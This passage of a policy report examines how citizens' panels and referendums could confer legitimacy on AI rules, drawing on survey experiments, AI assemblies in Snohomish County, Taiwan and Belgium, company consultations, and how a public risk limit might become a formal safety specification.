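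Oregon's Citizens' Statement mostly passes Lafont's test. She welcomes panels that give voters important facts and the main arguments for and against a proposal, and the Statement contains both. But it also shows how many members took each side, and a count such as 21 to 3 makes it very tempting for voters to defer to the panel. The Statement contains no request for this, but it can't prevent it. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, two political scientists who defend a limited use of panels as shortcuts, say that readers should examine the arguments if they are undecided, if the panel contradicts their opinion, or if its vote was close. Lafont agrees on all three points.

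### How losers judge a decision

Surveys can show whether people think a decision was fair and are willing to accept it, which matters to any government that needs people to comply. Lafont points out that surveys can't settle whether a panel's authority is legitimate, since that depends on the arguments.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,309 Irish adults, run in December 2020 and January 2021. The researchers described a plan for a basic income of €200 a week for every adult and asked respondents whether they supported it. Each respondent then read that Ireland had decided the other way. The researchers studied only people on the losing side because winners tend to accept a decision however it is made.

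The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision. They also varied whether a citizens' assembly had given advice first, and whether the decision followed that advice. Every respondent was on the losing side, so the assembly had disagreed with the respondent if the decision followed its advice and agreed with the respondent if it did not. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from the paper's regression results.

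| Who decided | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no panel | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, against a panel's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following a panel's advice | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, no panel | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, against a panel's advice | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following a panel's advice | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Averaged over the other conditions, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15, while a panel raised them by 0.70 and 0.36. A referendum without a panel scored higher than a parliament that followed a panel's advice. Combining a panel with a referendum scored highest, but most of the advantage over parliament alone came from the referendum.

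No group in the experiment read about a panel that made the final decision alone. *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism*, a survey of voters and elected representatives in Norway, comes closer to testing this. The survey covers panels of either 14 or 218 people and two topics, a ban on begging and the merger of municipalities. Most respondents wanted the panel to have a moderate influence on the decision. Support for a decisive influence was stronger for a referendum, even a non-binding one, than for a panel.

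The averages reported by Germann and colleagues suggest that it might matter whether politicians or voters overturn a panel, although the researchers conclude that it makes no difference. When parliament decided, rejecting the panel's advice made the process seem 0.93 points less fair than following it. In a referendum, the difference was only 0.06. The 0.87-point gap between those figures is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

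The paper compares each kind of panel with having no panel, and in those tests the differences between parliament and referendum are not statistically significant. A comparison chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than a planned test, and the equivalent gap for acceptance is smaller, at 0.62. Still, the researchers had expected this result. People may well resent politicians who reject a panel's advice more than they resent fellow voters who do the same.

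The panel's effect came almost entirely from people who didn't trust politicians. Among respondents who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10, adding a panel made no difference, even when the decision followed its advice. A referendum still helped a little with this group. So panels may reassure the people governments find hardest to reach, though these estimates are less certain because the groups are smaller.

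Koenen's *The effect of adding deliberation to a direct democratic process* describes an experiment on a local referendum in which a panel meets before the vote, after it, or not at all. Koenen thinks people might resent an extra stage that excludes them, or might trust the panel as a neutral source of reasons. The Irish averages favour the second possibility, at least for a panel that meets before the vote.

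### What happens when politicians ignore the panel

Convening a panel and then rejecting its advice might be worse than never convening one. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) tested this on 3,102 people in Flanders in June and July 2020. Respondents read invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the government convened 50 randomly selected citizens, who recommended two measures. It then adopted both, one or neither, and replaced any it rejected with its own. In the other two versions, the government decided without a panel, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

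The main comparison is with a government that only discussed the matter internally. On seven-point scales, adopting both of the panel's measures raised perceived fairness by 0.64 points and willingness to accept the decision by 0.45. It also raised trust in the government's transport decisions by 0.20 but had no clear effect on general trust in the government.

Adopting neither measure lowered fairness by 0.64 and acceptance by 0.53. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point, both on transport and in general. The government would therefore have done better not to convene the panel. The results were similar when Van Dijk and Lefevere made the comparison with the government that had consulted widely, except that the gain in trust on transport was no longer statistically significant.

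The Irish experiment found no such backlash. Parliament gained little or nothing when it overruled a panel, but it was no worse off than if it had never consulted one. The difference from the Flemish result is too large to be due to chance alone. Converted to the Irish scale, the Flemish loss in fairness would be about 1.1 points, whereas the Irish estimate for a parliament that overruled a panel was a gain of 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.5.

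One plausible reason is that the Flemish government convened the panel itself and then overruled it, which could look insincere. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse in which one person kept $17 of $20 and gave the other $3. People who had been able to speak beforehand thought the division less fair than people who had not. Irish respondents may also have expected less, because the recommendations of Ireland's real assemblies had sometimes come to nothing.

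Partial adoption is more common in practice than outright rejection. In the Flemish experiment, adopting one of two measures lowered the various ratings by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no panel. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to build trust through panels. Van Dijk and Lefevere report an OECD review of 55 panels in which about 40% had all their recommendations carried out, 50% had some and 10% had none. France's climate convention did worse. According to Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53% of its proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

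Politicians might limit the damage by explaining why they reject a panel's proposals, as Ostbelgien requires. Van Dijk and Lefevere didn't test this but recommend that later studies do. Such a test would be particularly useful because giving reasons is much easier for a government than promising to adopt everything a panel proposes.

### Liking the result or respecting the procedure

People may accept a decision because they like the result or because they think the procedure was fair. Liking the result probably matters more. Germann and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that the surest way to make decisions seem legitimate is to give more people what they want. Their own experiment can't measure that effect, because nobody in it got the result they wanted. It shows only that procedure makes some difference to people who lose.

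The higher ratings seem to come from the procedure rather than from the panel persuading losers that the other side was right. Germann and colleagues found that respondents in all six groups were equally likely to change their minds about the basic income.

The Flemish experiment varied the result as well as the procedure. Respondents first ranked eight transport measures. The researchers then scored the two measures the government adopted, from 1 (the worst possible pair for that respondent) to 13 (the best). Respondents at every score thought the process fairer when the government followed a panel, and less fair when it ignored one.

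Willingness to accept the decision depended more on the result. People who strongly disliked the measures were not clearly more willing to accept them because a panel had recommended them. People who were happy with the government's own choices didn't clearly mind that it had ignored the panel. People can think a procedure is fair and still refuse to accept a result they hate, so a panel's effect on perceived fairness is a poor predictor of how much it will reduce opposition.

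### Does it matter who sat on the panel?

Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which found that people outside a panel were more willing to accept its conclusions when they saw its members as people like them, even after allowing for whether they liked the result. But respondents also wanted the panel to include people who disagreed with them. Lafont takes this as a sign that people want someone on the panel who shares their position on the issue, and understand that others want the same. On her reading, they don't trust ordinary citizens merely for being ordinary.

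A later experiment by Germann, with 1,308 respondents, tested the effect of using a panel that is not a perfect cross-section of the public. A panel could again make a decision seem substantially more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership reduced this effect. Nearly every real panel has some bias, so an organiser who publishes honest figures on who took part may lose some public confidence, though hiding them would be worse if the press found out.

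In *Fair Enough?*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues ran a survey experiment on a real panel, the climate assembly that Luxembourg's government commissioned in 2022. They told respondents about its members' profile. People were more willing to accept the assembly's proposals when its members were representative, and when the members resembled them, but not everyone reacted this way, and the effect depended on what respondents already thought of such panels. Better recruitment may therefore do little to win over people who dislike the idea of a panel.

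### From a short scenario to a real dispute

Most of these experiments ask people to judge an invented decision within minutes of first reading about it. Of the Irish respondents, 22% couldn't correctly say afterwards whether a panel had been involved, 27% were wrong about whether parliament or voters had decided, and 40% couldn't recall the final decision. Some of the "losers" may not have realised that they had lost, which could partly explain why their average willingness to accept the decision was as high as 6.4 out of 10. The main findings were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, but analysing only those people can introduce bias.

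Neither of the two main samples was fully representative. The Irish one had too few people with little education or right-wing views, and 71% of its members supported a basic income, compared with 55% in an earlier representative survey. The Flemish one had too many men, older people and graduates. Random assignment still makes comparisons between the experimental groups fair, but the average effect in the whole population could be larger or smaller than in these samples.

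Everyone who reads the scenarios also learns about the panel. In a real referendum, all voters know about the vote, but many have never heard of the panel. If only half the public knew about a panel, and that half reacted as respondents did in the Irish experiment, the average gain in perceived fairness would fall from 0.70 points to 0.35. A panel's disadvantage compared with a referendum is therefore probably greater in practice than in the experiments.

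Publicity would not necessarily solve this, because people in a real dispute also hear from the panel's opponents, who may say that the organisers chose biased witnesses or that the government wrote the question to get the answer it wanted. The Irish and Flemish scenarios contained no such attacks. They also described a single decision, while a permanent council produces recommendations year after year. Germann and colleagues warn that a backlash might appear if politicians repeatedly rejected a panel's advice, even though one rejection did no measurable harm in Ireland.

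## Where have panels and mass votes been used on AI?

The best-documented panel on AI met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in May and June 2026. The county has more than 870,000 people, and its elected council wanted advice on how county offices should use AI.

### Snohomish County: three weekends and 35 recommendations

Two councillors, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, suggested the subject. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that the council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to approve the assembly. Civic Genius, a program of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran it with money from five foundations.

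The organisers credit the choice of subject to local journalists, who had used public records to show that officials in nearby cities were drafting emails, speeches and policies with ChatGPT. But The Herald dates the main reports to late August, a month after the council's vote. The reports therefore can't have prompted the vote, though they may have strengthened the case for the subject.

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses, then used software to draw a group that matched the county's population. It also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received free childcare and $500 for about 40 hours.

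Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. This explains why National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give the assembly's size as 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* gives 29. The assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, most of them before it started. The draw had balanced the 40 by age, gender, ethnicity and place of residence, but the remaining 29 may not have been balanced.

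On the first weekend, the members questioned experts and looked through a list of the AI tools the county already used. These included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and a program that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. Several members were surprised, and some were annoyed that nobody had asked residents first. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack trying to get past an automated operator, and began drafting. On the weekend of 6 and 7 June, they finished the drafts and voted.

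### One vote short

A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. The members approved 35 of more than 50, according to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). The final report also listed several dozen that won between 50% and 80% under the heading "broad support", so the total was probably nearer 60.

A proposal needed 80% support to pass, which meant 24 of the 29 votes. The proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of job, got 23 votes (79%), one short of passing. Eleven of the people originally recruited were absent, and a different draw of residents could easily have passed it. The council would do well to treat the result as strong support, whatever heading it is listed under.

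The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Seven others got more than 95% support, so at most one of the 29 members dissented on each. These included regular audits, a clear notice whenever a resident is dealing with an AI system, and a check by a county employee, with a right of appeal, when an algorithm's output harms a resident.

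The members also wanted humans to make all final decisions and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaked. They proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff, which would sort AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them.

Most of these are rules about procedure. The closest to a measurable safety requirement was one group's proposal that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, though others thought 5% more appropriate. The right figure surely depends on the task, since a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that sorts mail and terrible in one that handles emergency calls. Either threshold would also need a definition of an error and a way to count errors.

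### What the assembly couldn't discuss

No county employee addressed the assembly because the county executive's office kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Several members asked why they couldn't hear from the people whose work they were writing rules for. Ostbelgien's early assemblies had a similar gap, which made some of their recommendations easy to dismiss.

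Speakers from the technology business included a city councillor who also works for Dell and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, which works on government procurement. The chief executive warmly praised the members' questions in Greene Barrett's article, but his company supported and helped to write the article, so his praise is weak evidence that the process worked well.

Some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. Jessica Rhodes, who works in a primary school, told KNKX that the facilitators kept steering them back to the assigned question. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print them as an appendix. The facilitators had a reasonable case, because the council had asked about the county's own use of AI, but an assembly that can't widen its question depends heavily on whoever wrote the question.

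Members on both sides said their views had changed. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and came to see uses for AI in translation, while a software engineer who had come to promote AI gave more weight to its social effects. These accounts come from a few interviews, not a survey. The Federation for Innovation in Democracy was due to evaluate the process independently.

### Has the council answered?

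In January, The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would and wouldn't carry out, and why. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council had agreed beforehand to respond. The organisers said only that the council would formally receive the recommendations.

Members presented their report on 8 July. The council then "recognized" the assembly's work, according to the headline of Richmond (2026), *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, but this was a courtesy and didn't answer the 35 proposals. New America's announcement of a public discussion on 2 November, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, describes the recommendations but mentions no decision on them. An announcement of an event about the assembly's lessons would likely mention a new law, so the council probably hadn't passed one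 by then.

Four months without a full reply is not unusual. Ostbelgien's parliament, which has a legal duty to respond, took almost five months to answer its assembly on integration. Mead had warned that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but told Sanford he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away. He also said that the members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their ideas. If he's right, the council needs staff who can turn the proposals into workable rules, but the assembly never met those staff.

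### Taiwan: a panel, then a law

Taiwan and Belgium both convened randomly selected panels on AI in 2024, and a national law followed in Taiwan. The director of Civic Genius knew of no precedent for a later civic assembly on AI.

Taiwan already had a decade of experience with online consultation. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes vTaiwan, an initiative that uses the open-source tool Polis to inform government decisions. People write short statements, others vote on them, and Polis finds clusters of agreement in a large group.

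The 2024 exercise was closer to a panel. Fraudsters were selling bogus investments through online advertisements that showed celebrities' faces, sometimes in deepfakes (realistic fake images or video). The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and drew about 450 people from those who volunteered. On 23 March they met online for a day in groups of about ten, using discussion software from Stanford University, and gave their opinions before and after the discussions. They strongly supported requiring online platforms to check advertisers' identities and share responsibility for fraud.

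In July 2024 parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers' identities and to disclose when an advertisement contains a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. A platform that breaks the rules can become jointly liable for a victim's losses.

The law closely matches what the panel wanted and passed within four months. That speed suggests that much of the work was already under way. Online fraud was a major public grievance, and Taiwan had tightened its rules on investment advertisements the year before. The panel may have given ministers the confidence to impose duties on large foreign companies, but some law would probably have passed without it.

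The panel was loosely coupled to standing institutions. It advised a ministry, which fed the results into the government's plans, and parliament had no duty to answer it. The arrangement worked because the ministry that convened the panel wanted to use its answers, much as the committee chair did in New South Wales.

### Belgium: advice from a six-month presidency

In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. Its foreign ministry convened about 60 randomly selected residents in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. They discussed their hopes and fears about AI and wrote recommendations for the EU's future policy.

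The panel first met in February 2024, too late to influence the content of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU's institutions had agreed on that content in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the text in March, while the panel was still working. The members could still influence how the EU applied the law or what it did next.

The Belgian presidency, which received their report, was also about to end. A presidency lasts six months and can't bind the next one, and Hungary took over on 1 July. Unlike in Ostbelgien, nobody had the job of following up the proposals. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the panel as "attempted" in Belgium, which seems about right. They want citizens' assemblies to be central to the European Commission's work on AI. The Commission drafts EU laws,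 so a panel attached to it could at least report before the negotiations end.

### When a company convenes the public

AI companies have also consulted the public, and a company can change its own product without waiting for a parliament. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train a model. About 1,000 American adults, recruited through a survey company to resemble the population, used Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

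The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across opinion groups, and rewrote them for training. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained one small model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test.

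The participants heard no witnesses and didn't talk to each other, so this was closer to a sophisticated poll than to a panel like the Irish or Oregon ones. Keeping only widely shared statements also removes the disagreements, which are often what a policymaker most needs to know about. Weinberg similarly argues that if 200 of 10,000 comments raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, an automated summary may fold them into a vague category or omit them.

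The model trained on the public's list was a research model, not a product. Anthropic decided how much influence the list would have on its products, and later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Meta's Community Forums involve more discussion. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about how generative AI chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small online groups and questioned experts, and the lab surveyed them before and after. Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it did not commit to following them or to explaining any decision not to.

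These exercises don't report to a public body. A resident of Ostbelgien who dislikes the parliament's answer can vote against the majority at the next election, and an Irish voter can reject an amendment. Chatbot users can complain or switch to another product, but they can't make the company reply. A company could choose to publish a reasoned answer to every recommendation, as Ostbelgien's parliament does. That would be a considerable improvement, although the company would still choose the questions and could end the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

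### Votes without panels

Voters have made binding decisions about one part of the AI industry without a panel. On 3 November 2026, American towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

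Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A person could vote for a restriction on any of these grounds without having an opinion on whether AI models are safe, so the results don't show what voters think of AI itself. They do show that people will turn out to vote against visible local harms. These voters had the power to decide but only a campaign to inform them, whereas Snohomish's assembly had the time and experts to study data centres but was told to stick to its assigned question.

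Local measures like these would suit an Oregon-style review. The question is narrow, many of the relevant facts (how much water, whose bills) are easy to check, and a page of findings could reach every household in a small town at little cost.

In California, two organizations drafted a ballot initiative on AI safety without a panel. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each filed an initiative on children's use of chatbots for the 2026 ballot, then agreed in January 2026 to combine them. The deal spared both sides an expensive contest, but it also let a company help write rules that would bind it. A panel of voters could have examined the combined text for loopholes before anyone collected signatures, as Stojanović suggests for Swiss initiatives.

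### Proposals in Ireland and at the United Nations

Ireland may be the next country to hold a national assembly on AI. On 9 June 2026 James Geoghegan, a member of parliament for Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, called on the government to convene one on AI, digitalisation and technology. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the parliament's committee on AI, which he vice-chairs, recommended an assembly in its second interim report the same day.

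Geoghegan pointed to teenagers' worries about jobs and online safety, and to an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. He argued that all of society should have a say because AI will change every sector. That is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't define a panel's task well. An assembly asked about AI in schools, hospitals, work and online safety would probably struggle to produce a clear public choice, as the assembly on gender equality did.

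The committee can recommend an assembly, but the government and parliament would have to set it up and give it a question. The proposal doesn't include a referendum, and most rules on AI wouldn't need one, because they wouldn't change the constitution.

The Citizens' Track campaign wants to connect local "community assemblies" and a global citizens' discussion to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* lists supporters including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Missions Publiques, which organises citizens' panels. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva, then published recommendations for the next one. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for people who want to run their own assembly.

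The Dialogue can't pass laws, so even a full reply from it would be only a first step. Verhulst and Chwalisz doubt the value of a global assembly because no public authority at that level can enforce its recommendations. The Citizens' Track also plans for local assemblies, and a town or a school authority could act on their advice without waiting for the UN.

### The couplings tried so far

The table shows where each result went and whether anyone had to answer it.

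| Case | Who took part | Who received the result | Duty to answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, without discussion | The company | None | A research model; one principle adopted for Claude 3 |
| Meta, 2023 | More than 1,500 people in four countries | The company | None | Published results |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 people drawn by lot | Digital ministry | None | A law four months later, partly on existing plans |
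| Belgium, 2024 | About 60 people drawn by lot | EU Council presidency | None | Presidency passed to Hungary |
| Snohomish, 2026 | 29 of 40 people drawn by lot | County council | Promised | Formal recognition; no known decision by early November |
| Data-centre votes, 2026 | Local electorates | Not applicable: voters decided | Not applicable | Restrictions won nearly everywhere |

Nearly all of these panels were loosely coupled to a government or a company. Only the Snohomish panel was promised a reply, and the council there has not yet shown how tight that coupling is. Ostbelgien's permanent council held an assembly on the related subject of digital skills in 2022 but has not taken up AI safety.

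None of these cases combined a panel with a mass vote. No panel prepared a referendum question on AI, as panels in Ireland did on other subjects, or sent voters its findings on an AI measure, as Oregon's panels did for measures on casinos and criminal sentences. Panels could have sent voters findings on the 41 data-centre measures that were put to a vote on a single day.

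## Which coupling could suit the ratification of AI safety requirements?

No panel or mass vote on AI has yet set a limit on how dangerous an AI system may be. Any claim about how the Irish, Oregon or Ostbelgien design would handle such a limit is therefore an inference from other subjects, such as abortion, casinos and nursing. The same is true of breadth-first designs, in which the mass public acts before the panel.

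The answer also depends on which part of a safety requirement needs approval. A requirement such as "AI must be safe" has to be made much more precise before anyone can enforce it, and lay citizens can judge some parts of the resulting text far better than others.

### From a value judgement to a specification

A safety requirement starts with a value judgement about which harms matter most and how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. A threshold expresses that judgement as a quantity, such as a maximum yearly probability of some event. A safety specification then states the threshold precisely enough to check a particular system against it.

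According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a rigorous check would need a world model and a verifier as well as the specification. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification could forbid making certain pathogens, the world model would describe which sequences produce them, and the verifier would have to show that no order could result in one.

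By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through "collective deliberation". The paper deals mainly with the engineering and leaves open who should deliberate and who should ratify the result.

The table applies the three layers to a limit on the yearly probability that an AI system causes a mass-casualty event. The numbers are only illustrations.

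| Layer | Example | What lay citizens can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgement | No commercial benefit justifies more than a tiny risk of mass death | Nearly all of it |
| Threshold | The probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year | The level of risk, but not how to estimate it |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of forbidden effects, with the bound a verifier must establish | Its results in concrete cases, but not its mathematics |

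Knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone a better judge of how much danger the public should accept for faster medical research. Choosing the number is hard because few people have a feel for 1 in 10,000, but comparisons help. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges fail per decade, which is at most about 1 in 2,500 a year. Few bridge collapses kill 1,000 people, so a panel might well want a much lower figure for AI. It could also set several limits, with a lower probability for each larger death toll, which engineers call a societal risk curve.

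Nobody can check such a limit by waiting to see what happens. To be 95% confident that a yearly probability *p* is below 1 in 10,000, an inspector would need *n* disaster-free years of operation, where

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p* = 30,000.

Fifty systems would take 600 years to supply them, even if none changed. Any check therefore has to rely on a model of how disasters happen, and the model can be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With one step a day and *ε* at one in a million, the guarantee could fail with a probability of up to 3.65 in 10,000 over a year, more than three times the limit.

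Somebody has to decide whether the limit should allow for doubt about the model. This is largely a question of how cautious to be, so a panel could answer it even though it looks like a technical detail.

For general-purpose AI, the third layer is still mostly an aspiration. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, and think that only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A legislature could now ratify a specification for a narrow device such as the DNA machine, but for a large language model it would have to settle for tests, limits on use and outside inspection.

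### One limit, four routes

The next table traces the mass-casualty limit through each design. The times come from Ireland's process on abortion, Oregon's reviews and Ostbelgien's assembly on integration. For the breadth-first design, they come from England's health consultation and New Zealand's two votes on its electoral system. None of these concerned AI, so the last column is also inference.

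| Design and step | Who decides | Time in the model case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish: choose the question | Government and parliament | 4 months | They ask about AI in general and get no usable limit |
| Irish: recommend a level of risk | Panel | 5 months | Members split narrowly on the number |
| Irish: turn it into a proposal | Parliamentary committee, then government | 9 months | Politicians weaken or shelve it |
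| Irish: ratify | Voters | 4 months | Voters can't picture the effect and vote no |
| Oregon: write the measure | Petitioners | Varies | A company helps to write a limit it can easily meet |
| Oregon: examine the measure | Panel | 4 or 5 days | Members find a flaw they can't correct |
| Oregon: ratify | Voters | Next general election, up to two years away | Most voters don't read the findings |
| Ostbelgien: choose the topic | Permanent citizens' council | 8 months | The parliament has no power over AI companies |
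| Ostbelgien: recommend a level of risk | Citizens' assembly | 5 months | Members hear too few specialists |
| Ostbelgien: reply and ratify | Parliament | 5 months for a reply, longer for a law | Parliament accepts the aim but changes the number |
| Ostbelgien: review | Parliament, with the council | 15 months later | No data show whether companies kept to the limit |
| Breadth-first: collect concerns | Anyone who takes part online | 5 months | Organised groups dominate |
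| Breadth-first: draft rival limits | Panel | 3 to 5 months | Members can't use most of the comments |
| Breadth-first: choose a limit, then compare it with current law | Voters, twice | A year between the votes | The process stops after the first vote |

On the Irish route, the number probably shouldn't go into the constitution, because changing it would take another referendum. Voters could instead approve a general duty to limit catastrophic risk, with the proposed figure published beforehand, much as the Irish government published its outline of the abortion law. They would then ratify the principle and parliament's power to act on it. The panel's vote on the figure would also need to be interpreted cautiously. If 99 members split 52 to 47 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, another draw of members could easily have reversed the result and changed the limit by a factor of ten.

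An Oregon panel would be better at testing a limit than at choosing one. In 2010, members noticed that a sentencing measure would cover sexting. A panel on the AI limit might notice that the measure covered only deaths within one state, or left the company to estimate its own risk. The panel could warn voters, but they would still have to accept or reject the text as written. A short review before petitioners collect signatures would be more useful.

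An assembly of the Ostbelgien type would recommend a limit to a parliament, which would have to give reasons for choosing a weaker one. The reasons matter because a change such as raising the limit to 1 in 1,000 is easy to hide in an annex. Ostbelgien's politicians accepted only about a third of the first two assemblies' recommendations without major changes, so a panel shouldn't assume that parliament will adopt its limit. But the panel would be able to see any change to the limit and object to it.

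A breadth-first consultation would be good at finding harms that specialists had missed. But most participants would have had no briefing, so they would be guessing if asked to choose between risk limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Organisers could ask the public which kinds of disaster worry them and leave the limit to a panel.

### Speed, secrets and lobbying

The ratings below are also inferences from the non-AI cases.

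| | Irish-type | Oregon-type | Ostbelgien-type | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two years | A week for the panel, up to two years for the vote | About 18 months to a reply | Months for a first list of concerns, two years or more for a binding result |
| Revision as models change | Hard if voters approved the number | Needs a new measure | Council can return to the topic | Easy for the consultation, hard for the votes |
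| Secret information | Voters can't see it | Voters can't see it | Parliament can hear it in private | Participants can't see it |
| Technical content | Time to learn | Good for finding flaws in a short text | Time to learn, and a chance to check the result | Weak until the panel meets |
| Jurisdiction | A country | A state or city | Whatever its parliament controls | Can cross borders, but without legal force |
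| Resistance to lobbying | Strong in the panel, weak in the campaign | Weak in drafting and in the campaign | No campaign, but lobbyists can find the council and parliament | Weak in the consultation and the campaigns |

None of the four couplings is fast enough to approve models one at a time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each released only two major models a year, a slow pace by 2026 standards, about 15 would come out in 18 months, the time between the Irish panel's first weekend on abortion and the referendum, and about 28 in the 34 months of Ostbelgien's full cycle.

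Citizens would therefore have to ratify a rule that covers any model, and a regulator would have to apply it to each new one. DemNext's *AI governance* suggests that some delay is useful, because deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and take safety into account. That argument is reasonable for a rule meant to last ten years, but it would not justify leaving a dangerous model running while a panel met.

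Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than it was for marriage or nursing. A full list of forbidden pathogen sequences would help an attacker, and companies have commercial reasons to hide how their models work. The public text can say "pathogens on the regulator's list" and leave the list to people with clearance. A parliamentary committee can also hear evidence in private, which gives the Ostbelgien type an advantage, but only if the committee gets the evidence. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained in a letter to the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do.

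An Oregon panel meets for less than a week, so lobbyists have little time to reach its members. Once a question goes to the voters, however, anyone with enough money can buy advertising. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect AI companies and their opponents to spend far more on the 2028 US elections than they did on the 2026 midterms. A design without a mass vote avoids an advertising campaign aimed at voters, but gives lobbyists more reason to concentrate on politicians.

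The Ostbelgien type seems the best fit for the threshold, mainly because it has a set procedure for revisiting decisions. It would have to be attached to a parliament with real power over AI companies, which Ostbelgien's parliament lacks. A referendum makes more sense for a lasting principle, such as a rule that companies may not be the only judges of their own systems' safety. Where citizens can already force a vote, an Oregon-style review would be a cheap safeguard against badly drafted measures.

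### How the wording could drift

Whichever design a country chose, somebody would have to translate the public text into a specification. Suppose citizens approve the sentence "The chance that AI causes a mass-casualty event must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year." The drafters then require a verifier to show, for each deployed system, that the probability of the system directly causing at least 1,000 deaths within a year is below 1 in 10,000.

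The two texts look alike, but the specification is much weaker. The public text limits the risk from all AI, while the specification gives each system its own allowance. If 50 systems each sit just under the limit, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200.

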